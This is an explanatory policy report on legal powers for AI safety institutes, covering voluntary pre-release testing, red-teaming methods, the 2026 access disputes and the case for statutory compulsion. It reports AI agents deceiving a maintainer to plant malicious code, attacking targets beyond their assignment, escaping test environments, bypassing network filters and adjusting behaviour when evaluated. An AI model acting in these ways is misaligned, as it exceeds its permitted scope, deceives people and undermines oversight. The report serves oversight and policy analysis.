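# Legal powers for AI safety institutes: inspection rights, stop orders, royal charters and the case for compulsion

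## What AI safety institutes are and what the law lets them do

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and researches advanced AI models. Britain founded the first one in November 2023, and the United States, Japan, Singapore and others have since followed. Their staff often examine a model shortly before its release, with the developer's agreement. Most institutes have no legal power to obtain a model from an unwilling company, require changes to it, or block its release. Some legislators in London and Washington now doubt that voluntary cooperation is enough. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, including the lack of a statutory right of access to models and of any power to halt their deployment.

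### What the institutes test

Institutes concentrate on frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Because capabilities keep advancing, lawmakers who need a fixed threshold tend to base it on the amount of computation used in training. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, for example, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model on which others can build many products) trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that even Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada fall below this threshold. The companies above it are mostly American or Chinese.

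Pre-deployment testing is the testing of a model by an outside body before the developer releases it. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) set out the British government's plans for this work and named four subjects. Testers would measure how far a model helps someone commit cyber crime or acquire a weapon. They would try to break its safeguards, both by hand and with automated attacks, and closely examine individual components of those safeguards. They would look for abilities that could let a system escape its operators' control, such as deceiving them or copying itself without help. They would also study effects on society, including manipulation and biased output, and the department expected to do part of this work after release, when usage data and incident reports would exist.

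The department argued that the state should test models itself because most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the firms that built them, where no outsider could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also require very sensitive knowledge that only governments can access.

The same paper set limits that still define the institute's role. The institute would not certify any system as safe, would take no responsibility for release decisions, and was "not a regulator". Its tests therefore only provide information. If they reveal a fault, the institute leaves the developer to decide whether to fix it, delay the release, or go ahead regardless.

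### Britain's institute, 2023 to 2026

The British body began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which operated from April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute* (2026). Ministers later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, then turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) after the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced AISI's present name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, as he told the chair of a Commons committee in *Letter AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). In a written statement to Parliament ten days later, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he said the team worked on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that its work did not centre on free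 speech or on deciding what counts as bias. He also gave it a new criminal misuse team, to work jointly with the Home Office. Kyle presented the changes as a better label for priorities the team had always had, which is a little generous, since the 2023 paper had listed biased output among the things to evaluate. The episode illustrates AISI's legal position, since a minister could change its name and narrow its published remit by announcement, without a vote in Parliament.

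The AI Security Institute is large for a government research team. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

AISI has also moved within government. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Andy Burnham abolished that department on his first day as Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office itself, which supports the Prime Minister and cabinet. By September the Cabinet Office was announcing AISI's appointments, beginning with *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*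 (2026). The institute's website still places AISI in the old department on the page that carries de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the institute's two directors wrote at the end of November.

Moves of this kind can drive staff away. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, warned that civil servants leave when they are randomly reorganised. Losing staff is a serious problem for an institute that competes with AI companies for the same few hundred specialists.

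### Why a unit of a ministry can test but cannot compel

No Act of Parliament created the AI Security Institute (AISI) or lists its functions. None was needed, because British ministers can organise their own departments without a statute. They can set up a unit, hire scientists, spend money that Parliament has voted and sign agreements with anyone who is willing. AISI's recent work includes a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and an agreement of that sort needs only the consent of both parties.

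Officials need legal authority, however, to compel a developer to hand anything over. The classic case is *Entick v Carrington* (1765). Messengers acting for a Secretary of State had broken into the house of the writer John Entick and taken his papers under a warrant the minister had signed. The court found no law that entitled a minister to issue such a warrant, so the messengers were trespassers. A model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its test logs and its developer's internal safety reports are private property or confidential information. An official who seized them today without a statute would be in the same legal position as the messengers. Other Acts give ministers powers over companies for other purposes, but none gives AISI a right to examine a model.

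AISI instead relies on voluntary access, which a developer grants by agreement and may withdraw. The developer's own government can also restrict that access. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a House of Lords exchange from June 2026 in which a minister said AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. A peer replied that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make both models unavailable to non-US citizens.

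Ministers have had several chances to ask Parliament to give AISI more powers. In July 2025 an MP asked whether they planned to put it on a statutory footing with powers of its own. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems where they are used, such as in a hospital or bank. Three months later a peer asked about binding regulatory functions, and Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, responded by describing the institute's commitment to rigorous research. The government's position has since shifted somewhat. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported in September 2026 that the government would not support a backbench bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

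On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point, but at home he was still relying on voluntary cooperation. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he had asked the AI companies to be transparent and had offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. In the same announcement, the government promised to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill requiring essential services such as energy and water, along with data centres and managed IT providers, to report serious attacks within 24 hours, backed by tougher fines. This duty will not cover AI developers in their capacity as developers.

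### Power, duty, offence and sanction

Proposals to change this use four legal terms that are easy to confuse. A *power* lets an authority lawfully do something to others, or require something of them, that it otherwise could not. A *duty* is something the law requires a person or company to do. A *sanction* is the penalty for a breach. An *offence* is a breach that the law treats as a crime, which a prosecutor has to prove in a criminal court.

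An American bill shows how duties, powers and sanctions fit together. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, and it was still in committee in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) described its terms. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down and report certain incidents within 15 days. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or a shutdown. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day (about $7.3 billion a year) for defying an emergency order. Congress could go further and make defiance an offence, so that individual executives might face trial and prison, which a company cannot treat as a business expense.

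A law's powers apply only to the systems and incidents it covers. The Kill Switch bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Either fact would probably have put it outside the scope of the bill as introduced.

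AISI has functions but no legal powers. Developers owe it no duty, and they commit no offence and face no sanction if they refuse to cooperate.

### The American and European bodies

The American counterpart is a unit of the Commerce Department that grew out of the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In September 2026 an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*), and press reports have since called the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Like AISI, it evaluates advanced models, and it has a part in the administration's framework for testing them before deployment. It is far smaller, with an allocation of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth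 of AISI's (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). It also sits closer to the head of government. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information that CNA relayed (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). It had no statute of its own in June, when a House committee advanced a bill to put it into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

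Unlike AISI, a laboratory with no statutory basis, the EU's AI Office is a regulator that has had to acquire a laboratory's skills. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises developers under the AI Act of 2024. The Act explicitly covers general-purpose models, which it defines partly as models "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and puts additional obligations on developers of models that carry systemic risk. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer that refuses. It is uncertain how far the Office will use its powers. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues set out at length, argues that the Act has been repeatedly delayed and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile.

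### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Britain's choice to observe without compelling is the usual one. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty "AI middle powers", jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but still matter as markets or rule-makers. The sample includes the EU, Kenya and Nigeria, and leaves out the United States and China. They read the primary legal texts provision by provision and sorted their findings into four areas: assessment of systemic risk, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and their monitoring, and the reporting of serious incidents. Where they could confirm that a jurisdiction had no rule, they recorded that too. Specialists in the jurisdictions helped verify the entries.

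Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and almost every body with an evaluation role lacked the power to act on what it found. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to evaluate their models. Four in five of the authorities had mandates that predate general-purpose AI, and the prohibitions they enforce concern what a person does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Such authorities mostly have to wait until someone has been harmed before they can act.

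The study is a working paper with data as at 30 July 2026. Its headline percentage can mislead, because a government that publishes a lot of guidance lowers its share of binding provisions even if it also has one strict statute. The finding about evaluation bodies doesn't have this problem and is more telling, though "almost every" allows for an exception or two. The study concludes that governments can close many of these gaps by domestic law, before any international agreement. Leicht thinks such states achieve little by trying to constrain frontier developers and should instead govern how people deploy the models.

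A legislature that wants an institute to do more than observe therefore has four questions to settle. The first is whether the developer's consent is enough, given how voluntary testing has worked so far. If it is not, the second is which powers should replace or back it: to demand information and inspect, to approve a model before release, to order changes, or to order a halt. The third is whether the testers or a separate regulator should hold these powers, and whether that body can use them against a developer in another country. The fourth is what legal form, such as a statute or a royal charter, would let the institute and its powers outlast the government that set them up.

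## How voluntary testing before release works, and its record

Whether voluntary testing is enough depends partly on what developers have let the testers do. The most detailed accounts date from 12 September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both companies had reason to make the arrangement look good, but their accounts are specific enough for a reader to follow a test from start to finish.

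### From the agreement to the published result

Testing begins with an agreement that the developer is free to refuse. The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Its parent agency, NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), announced then that it planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, in close collaboration with the British institute (AISI). AISI has its own long-standing arrangements with the major developers. They don't entitle it to any particular model, because the developer chooses each time, and in September 2026 Anthropic left one out.

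The developer also decides how much the testers will see. OpenAI gave AISI far more access than an ordinary customer gets, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI received prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the company's internal guidance on biological misuse. It could also read the chain of thought (the written-out reasoning) of the models that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off some protections during the tests so that AISI could attack one layer at a time, and it suspended the system that would have banned the testers' accounts.

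Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access Anthropic gave the two bodies' testers. Anthropic supplied models at every level of protection, from none to full, along with design documents and a list of known weaknesses. Testers could also see the scores from its classifiers, which are separate models that check conversations for dangerous content.

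The unprotected versions matter because a tester who sees only the public product can't tell whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or its guardrails are blocking the answer. With the guardrails off, testers can measure what the model is able to do. They can then turn the guardrails back on and measure how well they hold.

The developer also decides how much time testers get. AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards started in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent (a product that operates a computer for its user) in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings roughly once a week. Anthropic kept daily communication channels with both institutes during critical phases.

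CAISI's experience with ChatGPT Agent suggests that a few days of testing would often be too short. Its team found two previously unknown weaknesses and at first thought them useless to an attacker, because other protections stood in the way. The team combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents only after further analysis, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. CAISI had received early access, but it attacked the released product, so the weaknesses were probably already in the version customers were using.

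The testers choose their own methods within the access they have. Most of this work is red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker. They mainly look for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that defeat the safeguards across many harmful requests. The government teams built an automated system that takes a weak attack and improves it step by step.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this. If Rost is right, a test that finds a fault is stronger evidence than one that finds none.

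The testers then report to the developer, which decides what to do. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports during the 2025 work. OpenAI dealt with some by changing the product, some by changing how it enforced its policies, and some by retraining its classifiers. AISI then attacked the new version. Anthropic patched several of the weaknesses the government teams found, and after one especially sophisticated jailbreak it rebuilt its safeguard architecture to deal with that whole class of attack.

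Ministers can only urge a developer not to release a system. In a speech in October 2026, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told the companies, "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*).

The institutes have varied in how much they publish about their tests. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gave an overview of the findings alongside a longer technical report. For the 2025 safeguards work, the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the two companies' websites for details, so the public learned of the government's findings mainly from the companies it had examined.

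Parliament has also had difficulties. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director, Byrne (2026), the MP who chaired that committee, complained that a July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then proposed a date in the recess.

### What the tests have found

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations, a figure they take from the annual report of AISI's former department. That count doesn't show how serious the vulnerabilities were. The change in OpenAI's safeguards over the summer of 2025 is more informative. By the end of that summer, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack on the full system, and its attempts set off so many moderation flags that a real attacker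 would probably have lost the account before finishing.

This evidence has some weaknesses. OpenAI itself reported AISI's favourable verdict. It had also commissioned more than 5,000 hours of other safeguard testing, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to AISI. Attackers without AISI's privileged access would have had much more trouble finding some of the failures. Neither company mentions delaying or cancelling a launch because of a government team's findings. On this evidence, voluntary testing improved the safety of products that the companies were going to release anyway.

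Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and limited it to approved partners because of its cyber security capabilities. AISI tested the model that month. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, told reporters later in April that the evaluation showed Mythos could exploit security weaknesses (ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

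About a week after Anthropic's announcement, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) warned company leaders that AI models were becoming able to find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them, work that had previously required rare expertise. Kendall also reported strong interest from other governments in AISI's methods, and promised that in July Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models. None of this required Anthropic to change anything, because a state that has tested a model can warn the people at risk from it whatever the developer does next.

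AISI's later work on Mythos 5, which Ticong (2026) summarises in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, was more troubling. Researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards, and it cautioned that the set-up did not resemble commercial use.

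AISI published this finding, which no developer would welcome. The episode also showed that testing can itself be dangerous, since the agent reached a real project from inside a government evaluation. Anthropic attributed the episode to failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour, and it paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened containment. A developer that controls access can pause testing on its own authority, whether or not it has a good reason.

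AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September 2026. The institute reported its results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout began, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, without being asked to. The rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 percent. Customers get the model with protections, so these rates measure its tendencies better than the risk from the product on sale.

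AISI also wrote Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use it.

### The loss of access in September 2026

AISI had trouble getting access in its first year too. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not yet let the institute test unreleased models. Such tests were routine by 2026, and the next interruption to access involved the American government.

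In June 2026 an order cut foreigners off from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after American officials learned of a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic took both off the world market for several weeks. Late that month the administration let the company supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Ticong notes that AISI could test Mythos 5 despite those limits.

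Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed the Financial Times' account of AISI's exclusion and called it the first time that AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic made generally available, runs on the same underlying model but blocks the sensitive cyber security and biology work that Mythos 5.1 allows vetted researchers to do. AISI therefore lacked access to the version that would have shown the most about the model's dangerous capabilities.

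Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, confirmed the exclusion when he wrote to Byrne in September that Anthropic had "made clear" at the time of release "that no organisations outside of the US had access" to Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports.

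Anthropic has not confirmed the reason. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times story, reports that some British officials suspected a request from Washington but had no proof. Anthropic declined to comment on the story, though it had earlier said it was coordinating with the American government to widen access at home and abroad. The company's pause in some external cyber evaluations is a weak explanation, because Anthropic reportedly gave the model to comparable American organisations.

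Anthropic published a test in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. The company warned that the test does not predict behaviour in the real world. AISI had caught Mythos 5 misbehaving, but it could not check the claimed improvement.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers until American authorities had reviewed them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cyber security. Politico cited two unnamed people, one familiar with the matter and the other a senior administration official. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately responded to Reuters, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British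 testers*. A day later an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government publicly stressed its close work with the United States and neither confirmed nor denied the request.

The official who spoke to Politico defended the request by saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, unless the British testers received Astra after an American review. That is possible, because the request as reported concerned the order of testing and did not ask the companies to exclude AISI permanently. The order still matters, because if a company launches soon after the American review, the British testers get the model too late to influence its safeguards.

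The report appeared two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro described these as the models in question and asked both companies to confirm the restriction, but neither had replied by publication. It is unclear whether AISI saw any of the three before launch.

### The October announcement

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give Britain early access without falling out with the White House (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). In his speech at Imperial College London the next day, Narayan announced that AISI's scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He added that the government had worked for weeks with Washington and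 the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release.

This is good evidence that AISI was testing at least one new frontier model, but weaker evidence that the September restriction had ended, because Google makes Gemini 4 Argon and the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express noted that the announcement did not specify all the models under evaluation, and that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. Narayan's phrase "retain access" is consistent with there having been no such loss, but it also implies that access had been in doubt, and is the closest thing to an official acknowledgement of the trouble.

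Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. That is a minimum, because the White House may have made its request some time before the press heard of it, and the exclusion from Mythos 5.1 dates from 1 September, six weeks before Narayan's speech. The minister did not say when AISI would receive that model.

Diplomacy brought about the October result. Narayan credited a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, along with talks at the United Nations in New York, and the Telegraph wrote that he had lobbied for the change himself. When Bloomberg asked how long it would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*), but he was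 "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation. Whether a British statute could have done better against an American request depends on jurisdiction.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In the same weeks the companies offered other kinds of outside scrutiny. The Hugging Face breach prompted Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, to ask Narayan on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Eight days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". He proposed third-party evaluators embedded in companies, coordination between companies and cooperation between states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match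 that commitment (ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026)).

AISI usually gets access to a model late in its development, and its tests are timed around a launch. Evaluators permanently embedded in the company could see things these tests miss, because they could follow a model through training and internal deployment (the company's own use of it, before or without a public release). A check tied to a public launch would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, which began during a test.

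The independence of such evaluators will depend on their terms with the company, which could choose them, pay them, restrict what they publish, or end the arrangement after an awkward finding. A pledge does not settle those terms, and the evaluators would have no more power than AISI to stop a release.

President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump also promised to appoint someone to oversee the accord.

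Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts and controls are in order, not whether its products are good. If the accord's auditors work the same way, they will check whether a developer follows its own safety procedures. They could do that thoroughly without ever attacking a model, as a tester would, and a developer with weak procedures might pass. But they could also catch failures that AISI is badly placed to see, such as a company skipping tests it promised to run.

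The accord includes Meta and xAI, which had not joined the embedded-evaluator pledge when Anthropic and OpenAI made it. The accord is not legally binding, so a signatory that dismissed its auditor would face no legal penalty under it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (2026) quotes the President calling it "morally binding".

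## The argument for legal compulsion, premise by premise

The argument for backing or replacing a developer's consent with legal force has five premises:

1. Some AI models could do grave harm to people outside the company that builds them.
2. Developers, left to themselves, lack sufficient reason to test thoroughly and to stop when a test goes badly.
3. A developer's consent to outside testing fails when it matters most.
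4. Testers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one well enough for an authority to act on what they find.
5. Compulsion would do more good than harm.

The importance of each premise depends on the power in question. The fourth matters a great deal for a power to ban a product but little for a right to read a developer's safety records, because officials can read documents without first deciding whether a model is safe.

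### Premise 1: some models could do grave harm to outsiders

Measurements by the AI Security Institute (AISI) support this premise. Its researchers found that current systems can be up to 90 percent more effective than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. That help is useful both to a biologist with a failed experiment and to someone trying to grow a pathogen. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling was getting faster.

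Models have already harmed outsiders on a small scale, as in the breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic also revealed that versions of Claude had broken into three companies' systems during cyber security tests, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* describes another case, disclosed by Meta on 6 August, in which a Meta model reached the internet and exploited a vulnerability after the security firm Irregular misconfigured a test.

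One could object that "grave" is too strong a word for these break-ins. President Trump has called fears about AI's risks a hoax. The most serious British incident so far, a November 2026 cyberattack that forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, is still under investigation. Burnham told MPs that its speed and nature pointed to AI tools, but IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that nobody has established who was responsible. Burnham also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown, and some of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

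In a letter to Burnham, which he read out in part, AISI's directors said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

The premise requires only that the danger could be real, though, and states regulate reactors and medicines on that basis. Uncertainty about the size of a danger is a good reason to want more information, so it supports a right to inspect even where it counts against a ban.

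Another worry is that the harm may come from developers outside the United States. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that Chinese developers release many open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are hard to control afterwards. Models could still do grave harm, but a law aimed at a few American companies would prevent less of it.

### Premise 2: developers lack sufficient reason to stop themselves

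A developer keeps the revenue from releasing a model but bears only part of the damage if the model hurts strangers. If it delays the release, its customers can go to a rival. Developers face both pressures even when they act in good faith.

Developers told the committee's MPs that they would not release unsafe models. The MPs also heard that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its own systems meet it, and former employees described commercial pressure and contract terms that discourage staff from raising concerns (Society for Computers & Law, *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as Prime Minister, told The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

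The best evidence on the other side is that companies paused some of their own work in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

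In September OpenAI went further and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an agent that bypassed a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

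These pauses were expensive and no law required them, so developers do sometimes stop themselves. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence against the premise, because the company found the fault in its own tests and gave up the launch before the product reached the public.

The other pauses are weaker evidence. They followed incidents in which models had escaped their test environments, and they lasted weeks. The companies decided when the danger had passed. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Its safeguards may well have been ready by then, but nobody outside the company had the right to check. Lieu and Moran had also introduced the Kill Switch bill in July, so the prospect of a law may have contributed to the companies' restraint.

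Anthropic had meanwhile loosened its own rules. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will have in place before it builds more dangerous models, took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026; Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*, 2026). Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

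The argument for the change is sensible, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the change removes the promise in the situation where competition makes stopping hardest. Anthropic's pause in August was partial and brief, so it doesn't show how the company would behave then.

Staff and executives at the companies have also said that they cannot slow down by themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that the industry needed to build a "brake pedal" (Isidore 2026, *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*). OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer later signed an employees' petition for tools to pace development, and Anthropic endorsed it, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In November Amodei published an essay proposing principles for AI legislation, including testing, auditing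 and independent evaluators. A company can have its own reasons to welcome regulation, especially if smaller rivals would find it harder to bear, but these people also have large stakes in fast development.

So the premise holds, but more narrowly than its supporters sometimes claim. Developers have reason to stop for a fault that would embarrass them and that they can repair within weeks, but much less reason to stop for months while a rival carries on.

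### Premise 3: consent fails when it matters most

A developer deciding whether to let outsiders test a model can be treated as comparing two costs. Let *p* be the chance that the testers find something bad, *D* the cost to the developer if they do (delay, repairs, lost customers), *T* the cost of the testing itself, and *R* the cost of being seen to refuse. A purely self-interested developer cooperates when

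*p* × *D* + *T* < *R*

Rearranging gives *p* < (*R* − *T*) / *D*. Cooperation therefore breaks down once the chance of a bad finding passes a certain level.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a bad finding would cost the developer $200 million, testing costs $5 million, and refusing would cost $25 million in reputation and political goodwill. The developer cooperates as long as *p*, the probability of a bad finding, is below (25 − 5) / 200, or 10 percent. A $50 million fine for refusal would raise the cost of refusing to $75 million and the threshold to 35 percent.

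| Chance of a bad finding | Expected cost of cooperating | No fine (refusal costs $25m) | $50m fine (refusal costs $75m) | $200m fine (refusal costs $225m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $9m | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 5% | $15m | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 20% | $45m | refuses | cooperates | cooperates |
| 50% | $105m | refuses | refuses | cooperates |
| 90% | $185m | refuses | refuses | cooperates |

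Without a fine, the testers see only the two models least likely to produce a bad finding and miss the other three, so their published results will make the industry look safer than it is. To secure cooperation at every value of *p*, the fine has to exceed *D* + *T* − *R*, which is $180 million here. It also has to be credible. If the developer thinks it has only a 50 percent chance of paying, a $200 million fine deters it only as much as a certain fine of $100 million, and it refuses again once *p* passes 60 percent.

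Daily fines need to be set with particular care. The ordinary maximum in the Kill Switch bill is $2 million a day, so a penalty would take 90 days to reach $180 million. By then, the developer could have launched the model and earned far more.

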